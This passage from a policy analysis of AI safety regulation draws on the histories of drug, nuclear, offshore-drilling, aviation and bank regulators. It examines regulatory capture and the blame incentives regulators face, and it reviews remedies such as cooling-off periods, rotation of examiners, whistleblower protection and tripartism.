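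Companies also became less cooperative after the FDA approved their drugs. By September 2004 they had not started 68 per cent of the 1,191 follow-up studies they had promised. The FDA could not fine them, and suspending a drug's approval would have punished patients as well. An AI safety regulator could reduce both problems by having a separate office monitor released models, with its own power to impose fines.

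### Adding blame to the approval rule

The earlier approval rule assumed that the regulator cares about harm and delay exactly as much as society does. Suppose instead that it bears a share a of the blame for harm and a share b of the blame for delay. As before, p is the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm of a wrongful approval and D the cost of a wrongful refusal. The regulator's own expected cost is then apH if it approves and b(1 − p)D if it refuses. It approves when

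apH < b(1 − p)D, or equivalently p < bD / (bD + aH).

With H = 100 and D = 5, the thresholds are:

| Blame for harm (a) | Blame for delay (b) | Approves if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% |

Only the ratio of a to b affects the threshold. So a regulator that bears a tenth of the blame for each error chooses the same threshold as one that bears all the blame, but it has less reason to investigate carefully.

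Wrongly approving a model can do more harm than wrongly refusing one. If a model has a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous, the expected loss to society is 3 from approving it and 4.85 from refusing it, so a regulator with the 1 per cent threshold causes an avoidable loss of 1.85 by refusing. If the chance is 15 per cent, the expected loss is 15 from approving and 4.25 from refusing, so a regulator with the 20 per cent threshold causes an avoidable loss of 10.75 by approving. Excessive caution could still do more harm in total if far more models have small risks than large ones.

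Drug regulators are the standard example of regulators who are blamed heavily for harm and lightly for delay, because the victims of a bad drug are easier to see than the patients who missed a good one. Delay is much more visible in AI, because a developer knows exactly which model the regulator is holding back and has the resources to complain loudly, and a rival country may release something similar in the meantime. Trump already made this kind of argument in his nuclear order, which criticises the NRC for ignoring the "domestic and geopolitical costs" of avoiding risk.

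Officials may also receive less blame than the harm warrants. If criminals use an approved model to attack a hospital, the public can blame the criminals, the developer or the hospital's poor security. The head of the regulator may have left office by then. The amount any official can lose is also limited. Suppose H is 1,000 and D is 5, so the regulator should approve models with up to a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, but the worst personal consequence for officials is equivalent to a harm of only 100. Officials would then accept up to a 4.8 per cent chance, nearly ten times the right threshold.

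If a model causes a visible disaster, a single regulator that approved it by name has no other agency to share the blame with, and every later approval becomes riskier for the officials who sign it. In a country that sees itself as racing a rival, the regulator will therefore most likely be too permissive before the first serious accident and too cautious after it. This is a prediction from theory, since no country has had a frontier AI licensing body long enough to test it.

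### Promotion and safety in one body

A legislature influences both kinds of blame when it writes a regulator's mandate. If the regulator must also promote the industry, delay means failing at one of its own tasks. The industry's growth is also much easier to measure than safety.

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both developing civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. In public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own staff and laboratories expressed doubts about the emergency cooling systems that were supposed to prevent a meltdown. Critics accused the commission of playing down such doubts to protect the industry. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency.

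The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and other payments, and regulated the safety of drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The presidential commission that investigated found that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight. It also found that the service lacked money and expertise and had not kept its skills up to date as drilling moved into deeper water. The government then split leasing, revenue collection and safety among three bodies.

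Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. It found that the agency and the plant's operator had known for years that a large tsunami could cut off all power to the plant, but that the agency had not made the operator fix the problem. In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a regulator outside the economy ministry.

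These cases make it plausible that a duty to promote an industry weakens safety regulation, but people remember them because they ended badly. A fair test would also include regulators that had both duties and no disaster. The US Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote aviation until 1996, and flying became much safer during that period. Promotion and safety conflict less in aviation because airlines lose passengers when planes crash. They conflict more when an accident would mostly hurt people other than the firm and its customers, which is true of many of the worst risks from frontier models.

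### The opposite complaint about the NRC

Separating safety regulation from industry promotion removes one bias but can create another, because the new safety body gets no credit for the industry's successes. Critics say this happened to the NRC. Trump wrote in his order that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but that only two reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation. In NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*, the head of Constellation, a large nuclear operator, complained that the industry wastes time "answering silly questions".

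The comparison exaggerates the NRC's role. The order acknowledges that the NRC authorised more reactors than the two that began operating, so something other than licensing must have stopped the rest. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged public support, and construction costs rose sharply. Strict regulation contributed to those costs, but the raw count doesn't show how much.

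Congress tried to correct the balance in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026), the NRC at first argued that this was nothing new, because efficiency had been among its principles since 1991. But in January 2025 its commissioners approved a statement that the NRC protects the public "by enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. The NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025) describes guidance for staff to consider what can go right as well as what can go wrong.

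Trump's order goes further. It adds "facilitating nuclear power" to the mission and sets an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, which it enforces by capping the fees the NRC can collect. It also requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations in line with a policy of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050.

The NRC has begun issuing the new rules. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that a licensing route for advanced reactors, adopted in March 2026, omits a proposed requirement to keep the public's radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, and relies on the NRC's general radiation standards instead. Another rule lets applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. The NRC says it will still review each application independently, but FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*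 quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell as saying the agency has lost its "most experienced folks". A third rule, described in the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. It is too early to know how these changes will affect safety.

A regulator needs to consider the losses from delay, because one that gave them no weight would refuse every model with any risk at all. The ADVANCE Act's wording is compatible with the approval rule, in which D counts alongside H. The order's target for the industry's growth, however, gives officials a reason to approve even when the expected harm is greater than the benefit. An AI safety law could follow the act by requiring the regulator to estimate and publish the losses from each delay, while leaving growth targets to another department. The American AI centre is closer to the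 order's model, with "Innovation" in its name and a home in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.

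## Regulatory capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interest. The industry can do this by changing the law or by changing how an agency applies it. Officials can also make bad decisions because of budgets, reputation or a badly written mandate, but this is not capture unless an industry deliberately influenced the decisions.

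### What a claim of capture has to prove

By this definition, anyone who alleges capture has to supply three things:

1. An account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong. For an AI safety regulator, this could be a standard written in statute, or the approval rule with values of H and D that the legislature has chosen.
2. A shift in policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
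3. Action by the industry that aimed at this shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry profits from a rule doesn't prove capture, because almost every rule makes somebody better off. Showing that the industry had a motive doesn't prove it either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer for large corporations, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator, because he expected it to come to share the railways' views. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often cited as proof of capture, shows only what one interested observer predicted. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest of the American cases to meeting it, but even there they find the proof of the airlines' intent and action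 incomplete.

The public interest is often the hardest part of a capture claim to establish. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes a California woman's lawsuit against Citibank over late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. As a result, Citibank's fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. The timing looks suspicious, but Kwak notes that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee limits could plausibly make credit cheaper. Another regulator's decision to let the lender IndyMac backdate new capital, so that it looked sounder than it was, is much harder to defend because the agency failed to enforce its own rules. An AI law with specific duties would likewise make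 capture easier to detect than one that merely required models to be safe.

Capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely. Evidence of some capture therefore does not by itself justify abolishing a regulator. Other interests, such as unions and activists, can also capture an agency, and AI safety organisations could try to do so.

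Suppose a regulator approves a model despite a worrying test result. At least four explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Why the regulator approved the model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agreement | Officials weighed the evidence and thought the developer was right | A second team, with no contact with the developer, reaches the same decision |
| Incompetence | Officials misunderstood the test | Similar mistakes also hurt developers, for example through refusals of safe models |
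| Political interference | A minister wanted approval for the government's own reasons | The minister gave instructions that no developer had asked for |
| Capture | The developer worked to change the decision | The developer's efforts preceded a change that the test results do not justify |

These explanations can overlap. A developer may lobby a minister, who then pressures the regulator, or an industry may persuade a legislature to cut the regulator's budget until it can no longer do competent work.

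### Concentrated gains and dispersed losses

The economist George Stigler (1971) gave the best-known explanation of why industries have an advantage, analysing regulation as a product that industries demand and politicians supply. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that because governments can compel people, they can offer firms things that firms cannot get by themselves, including subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and fixed prices. Firms provide campaign contributions, fundraising and jobs in return.

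AI developers have an advantage in lobbying the regulator because a few companies share the gains from a weaker rule, while the losses are spread across the public. Suppose a weaker rule saves three developers $100 million each and costs 100 million people $10 each. The public loses $1 billion and the developers gain $300 million. But each developer has a reason to spend millions on lobbying, while a citizen who spent an afternoon reading the proposal would lose time worth more than $10. People have even less reason to organise against a small increase in the risk of an AI disaster, because most of them will never know whether the rule affected them. Some of the possible victims also live abroad and have no vote.

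The economist Sam Peltzman qualified the theory in 1976. In his model, an official who wants political support gives the industry concessions only until one more would lose as much support among consumers as it would gain. The industry therefore rarely gets everything it wants, and it should get less when a visible accident makes the public pay attention.

Stigler's own evidence was weak. He found that American states where railways carried freight over shorter distances had stricter limits on the weight of trucks. He inferred that railways had obtained protection where trucks competed with them most. Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation, that freight travels shorter distances in densely populated states, where heavy trucks also endanger more people. Within about a decade of his article, the United States had also deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental rules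 that business opposed. ProMarket (2021) concludes that the theory does poorly at explaining how regulation begins or ends. The theory gives good reasons to expect industry to have an advantage, but does not show that industry usually wins.

### Stricter rules that keep out rivals

Capture can make regulation stricter as well as weaker. If a licence costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion spends 0.5 per cent of its revenue on the licence, while one with revenue of $100 million spends half. The larger company may gain more from losing a competitor than it pays for the licence. A rule that exempts existing models has a similar effect, because only newcomers bear its full cost.

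Carpenter and Moss contrast this kind of capture, which worried Stigler and earlier scholars, with what they call corrosive capture, in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement. They think most recent complaints concern the corrosive kind. They also warn against assuming that a barrier to entry is the result of a plot. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a safety rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He presumed that the firms now valued the rule as an obstacle to newcomers, but rules can also survive through inertia or public support.

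Carpenter's earlier model of reputation gives another reason for caution about inferring capture, because established firms in the model get faster decisions without influencing the regulator. A small developer's AI system can also be as dangerous as a large developer's, so a costly rule may be justified even if it drives some firms out of the market. It is more suspicious if incumbents oppose a cheaper rule that would provide the same safety.

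### Paying for silence

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, final version published in 1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how much it would cost to stop a regulator from hiding what it knows. They model a Congress, an agency and a firm whose costs are either low or high. Congress covers the firm's costs and pays it an additional amount. A low-cost firm can make extra money if Congress does not know that its costs are low. The agency sometimes discovers the firm's true costs and sometimes learns nothing. It can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it has found and report that it found nothing.

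Let S be the amount the firm gains from the agency's silence. Giving officials a benefit worth $1 costs the firm more than $1, because bribes carry legal risks and officials value favours less than cash. Laffont and Tirole write this cost as 1 + λ, where λ is the extra cost of transferring the benefit. The most that the firm can offer is therefore S / (1 + λ), and officials motivated only by personal gain will reveal the evidence if their reward R for doing so satisfies

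R ≥ S / (1 + λ).

Suppose a developer would lose $500 million from a refusal and must spend $10 to give an official a benefit worth $1 (λ = 9). The official's reward for resisting capture would then have to be $50 million. Even if λ were 99, it would have to be $5 million, far more than any civil service pays as a bonus. A legislature can instead make it more expensive to transfer benefits to officials, for example by restricting the jobs they may take after they leave. It can also reduce the amount the developer has at stake, which Laffont and Tirole emphasise. A regulator that could allow a limited release would put less of a developer's money at stake than one that had to choose between full approval and a ban.

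Laffont and Tirole include an official's concern for public service in λ because it makes favours from industry less attractive. A committed official may have a λ so high that no realistic offer would sway them.

The model also implies that an industry has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance. A developer wants the regulator to hide evidence of danger, but has no reason to want evidence of safety hidden. Suppose 5 per cent of AI models are dangerous and tests detect 80 per cent of those, with no false alarms. If an honest regulator reports finding nothing, the chance that the AI model is dangerous falls to about 1 per cent (0.01 / 0.96). If the regulator hides every danger it finds, the same report leaves the chance at 5 per cent. With the earlier values of H = 100 and D = 5, the AI model cleared by the honest regulator should pass and the other should not, but a legislature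 that saw only the two reports could not tell them apart.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can also lose control because the firm has the data and the engineers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe to fly, lets employees paid by the manufacturers do much of this work on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, but had delegated 79 by November 2016.

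Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor. The software could originally move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated, but Boeing's engineers raised that limit to 2.5 degrees during development. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know that Boeing had also extended the software to low-speed flight. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated the software on two planes, which crashed, killing 346 people.

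Boeing had a financial reason to keep training requirements low. Investigators for the US House transportation committee found that it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

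Carpenter and Moss require a consistent or repeated shift for capture, so deceiving a regulator once does not qualify. The committee did find signs of a wider pattern. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected to safety demands, and 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who answered a 2016 company survey about their work for the FAA reported undue pressure. Congress had also encouraged more delegation, with the industry's support. The case is therefore strong evidence that dependence is dangerous, but weaker evidence of capture in the full sense. Delegation alone can't explain the crashes, because the FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became safer.

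An AI safety regulator that relied on developers' own tests would be in a weaker position than the FAA, which could compare a manufacturer's claims with decades of flight data and accident investigations.

### A shared outlook

Officials may also favour an industry because they have come to share the views of people who work in it. Kwak calls this cultural capture and describes three ways it works. People tend to trust members of their own group, defer to those with higher status, and adopt the views of people they know socially.

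He draws on laboratory experiments for the first two. Participants sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. In another experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their answers to a trivia quiz, and others then offered them more money in a bargaining game. Both effects are well established in the laboratory, but the experiments do not measure how much either one changes an official's decision about a bank or an AI model.

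Kwak reports that during a 2010 visit to a large bank, an executive mistook a bank supervisor for a member of the new consumer protection agency's team. The supervisor replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment. An AI safety regulator might attract equally committed people, but many would probably have studied and worked with the developers' staff, and would depend on them for technical advice.

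Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that an outlook shared with firms determined an official's decision, because the official can hold the same belief for good reasons. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the shared outlook counts as capture only if firms set out to create it for their own benefit and the public suffers as a result.

### The revolving door

A future job may be the most practical way for a company to reward an official for silence. Other officials don't learn of a secret bribe, but everyone can see whom a company hires. Each friendly official who gets a good job makes the next one more confident that leniency will be rewarded. But employers may want people who understand the rules and have shown that they can win difficult cases, in which case the prospect of a job would make officials tougher. Studies have found evidence for both effects.

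Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) studied US patent examiners, some of whom left to work for firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, and much of this leniency extended to firms that might have hired them. Later patents cited the additional patents less often, which suggests that they were of lower quality. This is some of the strongest evidence of leniency, since the researchers could observe individual decisions and a measure of their quality. Jobs were not assigned at random, however, so firms and examiners may have been well matched in ways that the data do not capture.

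Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) found mostly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined private law firms were tougher on average, which fits the idea that they were demonstrating their skill. However, the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers in the Washington office and those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC.

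David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used about 35,000 published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi suggest that strict and complicated rules make a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks. If so, regulators may have a reason to make rules more complicated than necessary. But the study compares flows of workers with enforcement across states, so it cannot rule out that individual regulators traded leniency for jobs.

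The difference between patent examiners and SEC lawyers probably reflects what their future employers want. A firm that files patent applications benefits from a lenient examiner, while a law firm benefits from hiring a formidable litigator. AI officials who approve models would be more like patent examiners, and those who prosecute developers would be more like SEC lawyers. Because there are few frontier developers, an official who offended one could lose access to a large share of the available jobs.

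### What two studies of AI policy found

Research on regulatory capture in AI is at an early stage, partly because few countries have an AI regulator to study. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The interviewees came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mainly in the United States, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

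Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. It includes persuading officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, and steering discussion towards the technical details that companies understand best. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and selective release of information in nine. Most interviewees worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

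As Wei and colleagues stress, most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They also disagreed about the public interest, naming 14 goals for regulation. The counts show which kinds of influence informed observers noticed, but not how often companies used them or whether this influence changed any policy. The absence of company staff may also have affected the answers.

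In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed, and call capture an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 articles at random from a collection they had assembled and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They recorded 249 instances across 89 of the articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and attempts to evade the law. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

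Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, so these figures do not mean that industry has captured 89 per cent of AI policy. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from their own collection but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

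The list is also much broader than the definition used here. It includes exaggerating what a technology can do, breaking existing laws and "playing victim". A company can infringe copyright without having influenced any regulator. The list also counts governments that repeat an industry's arguments, which they may do because they agree with them. Neither study compares a policy with what it would have been without the industry's efforts, so neither can establish capture. They are more useful as lists of what a legislature should watch for.

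### Companies that ask to be slowed down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

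According to Stigler's theory, market leaders may welcome regulation if it hurts their rivals more than it hurts them. A slowdown could preserve the lead of the four companies. Another, more innocent explanation is that each company may want to go slower but be unable to do so alone, because its competitors would overtake it. A rule that bound them all would then serve both the companies and the public.

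The appeal does not meet the definition of capture. The four leaders acted publicly, but their intent is uncertain, no binding rule followed, and people disagree about whether a slowdown would be in the public interest. The details of any resulting law would be better evidence. A limit on the largest training runs would protect the leaders poorly, because smaller developers could catch up. A freeze on new licences, or an exemption for existing models, would protect them much better. Their private lobbying would also be useful evidence, since Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

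### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, a provision that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

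The evidence of industry action is much better here because the company wrote a specific text and gave it to legislators. But a draft does not change policy, so this was at most an attempt at capture. It is also unclear whether every provision worked against the public. A court hearing would slow the government in an emergency, which could be disastrous if a model were already causing harm, but it would also protect developers from arbitrary orders. According to WLRN, the FRONTIER Act would instead license the evaluators and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

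Whether Anthropic's bill looks like capture also depends on what it is compared with. It looks like an attempt to weaken regulation when compared with the FRONTIER Act, but even a weak law could be better than no federal law on frontier models, provided that it did not displace stronger state protections. If Congress passed the bill because of Anthropic's lobbying and the public lost some protection compared with a feasible stronger law, the result could be weak capture. If the bill removed state rules that were worth more than the federal ones replacing them, the public would be worse off than with no federal law at all, and the capture would be strong.

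## Remedies for capture

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which examines many American banks, has policies to stop banks from capturing its examiners. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, groups them by aim in *Bank Supervision* (2020). Some reduce what a bank could gain from capture, some block ways to reward an examiner, and some promote a culture of independence. An AI safety regulator could copy all of these, but it would have to recruit from a handful of companies, and some of the standard remedies make recruitment harder.

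### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period restricts the work officials may do for some time after they leave, which makes a future job less valuable as a reward for leniency. US federal law bars senior officials for a year from contacting their former agency about its business, but they can still join a company they regulated and advise it behind the scenes.

The ban applies only to officials whose salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used the records of 22 million federal employees to test whether officials kept their pay below it. In 33 agencies, unusually many people earned just under the threshold. The researchers estimate that 49 per cent of staff in these agencies responded to the prospect of an outside job, and gave up an average of $6,400 in pay to escape the ban. Their earlier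 working paper, *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), put the figures at 31 per cent and $11,000, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013, and its salaries began to cluster below the threshold only in 2014. SEC lawyers above the threshold then stepped up their enforcement, which is good evidence that a ban can reduce leniency. The 33 agencies also issued fewer rules than others, but this is weaker evidence because those agencies differ from the others in many ways.

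Kalmenovitz and colleagues then simulated the effects of other policies. Extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Doubling the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials would reduce leniency by 50 per cent and the supply of recruits by 4.1 per cent. The longer ban does little partly because officials can keep their salaries below the threshold for the ban, so an AI safety regulator should apply its ban to everyone who assesses models, whatever they earn.

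The scope of a post-employment ban matters more than its length. Engineers who return to a frontier developer to train models rarely need to contact the regulator, so a ban on contact would hardly affect them. A ban on working for any frontier developer would remove most of their best-paid options, and many engineers would never join the regulator as a result. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues against applying one rule to every agency.

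A regulator can also check the work of departing staff. According to Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020), the FDIC had no process for learning where departing examiners were going, which made it hard to decide whose files to review. An AI safety regulator could ask all departing staff where they are going and rerun some of their tests on stored copies of the models. This would deter fewer recruits than a long ban, and it would increase the chance of catching leniency, which had the larger effect in the simulations.

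### Limits on shareholdings

Shares can bias an official even if no company offers a reward. An official who owns $2 million of shares in a developer would lose $100,000 if refusing its model cut the share price by 5 per cent. Staying out of decisions about that developer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the official could gain by refusing a rival's model. The safest rule is to require technical staff to sell their shares in all frontier developers.

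Having to sell shares could be expensive for recruits, who may hold much of their wealth in a former employer. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and a sale may bring a large tax bill. The US government already lets federal officials defer capital gains tax when ethics rules require them to sell, and an AI safety regulator could also give recruits a fixed period to find a buyer. Little direct evidence shows how much limits on shareholding change regulators' decisions, but the conflict of interest is plain and most of the cost comes at the start. Wei and colleagues also recommend conflict-of-interest reviews and AI training for government ethics offices, whose staff may not recognise less obvious interests, such as a stake in a developer's main supplier.

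### Pay and in-house testing

Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that high pay deters corruption because officials have more to lose if their employer dismisses them. The deterrent works only if they could not earn as much elsewhere. Engineers at an AI safety regulator will usually earn less than they could at a developer, so dismissal might increase their income.

Higher pay is more useful for keeping experts. In an early version of their study of bank regulators' careers, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2013) found that regulatory agencies struggle to retain their most skilled staff. PBS reports that the most educated regulators in the study left soonest. But pay is only part of why experts leave. GAO found that the FDA was losing experienced drug inspectors partly because of travel, workload and poor work-life balance. RAPS quotes GAO's warning that these losses were already affecting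 the FDA's ability to meet its inspection goals.

Skilled staff allow a regulator to run its own tests, which makes it harder for a developer to control what the regulator knows. The regulator can detect false results without repeating every test. Suppose a developer submits 20 test results, four of them false, and the regulator reruns five at random. If a rerun always exposes a false result, the regulator has a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one. With only one false result, the chance falls to 25 per cent, so the regulator should always repeat the few tests on which its decision depends.

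A regulator can test AI models in-house more easily than aircraft, because it can copy a model but cannot cheaply build a second airliner. The regulator still needs expensive computing power and a legal right to test the same version the developer uses. Wei and colleagues recommend public AI infrastructure and reporting requirements that would help officials verify what companies tell them.

### Rotating examiners

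Examiners who visit the same company for years may come to trust it too much. Rotating examiners among companies interrupts these relationships, and the next examiner may notice what the last one missed.

The best evidence for rotating inspectors comes from the FDA's inspections of medical device factories. George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah studied 4,767 inspections over seven years. According to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, the risk of a later product recall was 21 per cent higher when the same investigator inspected a factory a second time, and 57 per cent higher after a third inspection. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball says that an investigator's findings on a first visit predicted recalls well, but those on later visits were much less informative. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked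 to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports that the researchers estimated rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 per cent.

The FDA did not assign investigators at random, so it may have sent some of them back to factories that already had problems. The pattern fits complacency as well as capture, but rotating investigators would help with either.

In November 2024 GAO found that the FDIC, unlike the other federal bank regulators, did not require the case managers of large banks to rotate after a few years. GAO (2026) was still urging it to do so. The main drawback of rotation is lost knowledge, which could be substantial in AI because each developer has its own software, safeguards and test methods. A regulator could reduce this loss by rotating a few members of each team at a time.

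### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

A developer can hide a dangerous test result only if everyone who knows about it stays silent. If ten engineers know, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If legal protection doubles each engineer's chance, the figure rises to 89 per cent. Protection also helps the regulator's own staff report a manager who has hidden a finding.

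Non-disclosure agreements, which forbid employees to reveal what they learned at work, are one obstacle to whistleblowing. *Building Human Capital* cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that legal limits on these agreements led to a substantial increase in workplace safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers. The increase shows that the agreements had been keeping information from the regulator, though it does not prove that workplaces became safer.

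There is also evidence that rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money it recovers. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where these rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14 per cent in other industries. Other differences between health care and those industries may explain part of the gap.

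The False Claims Act's formula suits AI safety less well because a share of a fine is worth nothing if the whistleblower prevents the harm before anyone has broken a law. An AI safety regulator would therefore need to offer fixed payments for important warnings. Rewards may also attract weak claims, and a careless disclosure could reveal how to misuse a model. A confidential channel to trained investigators would reduce both risks. Whistleblowers need protection more urgently than rewards, but the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

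### Tripartism

A developer that the regulator refuses will usually appeal. Nobody has a similar incentive to appeal against a wrongful approval, because each member of the public has so little at stake. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose to fill this gap by making a public-interest group a third party to regulation, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group would have three rights:

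1. It could see all the information available to the regulator.
2. It could take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm.
3. It could sue or prosecute the firm under the same law as the regulator.

Their argument starts from the political scientist John Scholz's game about a factory that emits sulphur. The firm can comply with the purpose of the law or evade it, and the agency can be flexible or insist on every rule. The table shows the pollution removed and the firm's cost each year.

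| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In a single year, evasion saves the firm $1 million whatever the agency does, and strictness removes 25 more tons whatever the firm does. The firm therefore evades and the agency is strict, which removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would be better off with 100 tons at $2 million. They can avoid this outcome if they deal with each other year after year. If the agency starts out flexible and becomes strict only after the firm evades, a firm that keeps evading saves $1 million in the first year but pays an extra $1 million in every later year, so complying is worthwhile if the firm cares enough about the future.

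Capture can undo this solution. Suppose 25 tons of sulphur are worth $1 million to the public, and that lobbying makes the agency give a weight α to the firm's costs and 1 − α to the public's benefit. When the firm evades, becoming strict brings the public $1 million and costs the firm $2 million. The agency will do so only if

(1 − α) × 1 > α × 2, or equivalently α < 1/3.

Once α is above a third, the firm can evade every year without punishment.

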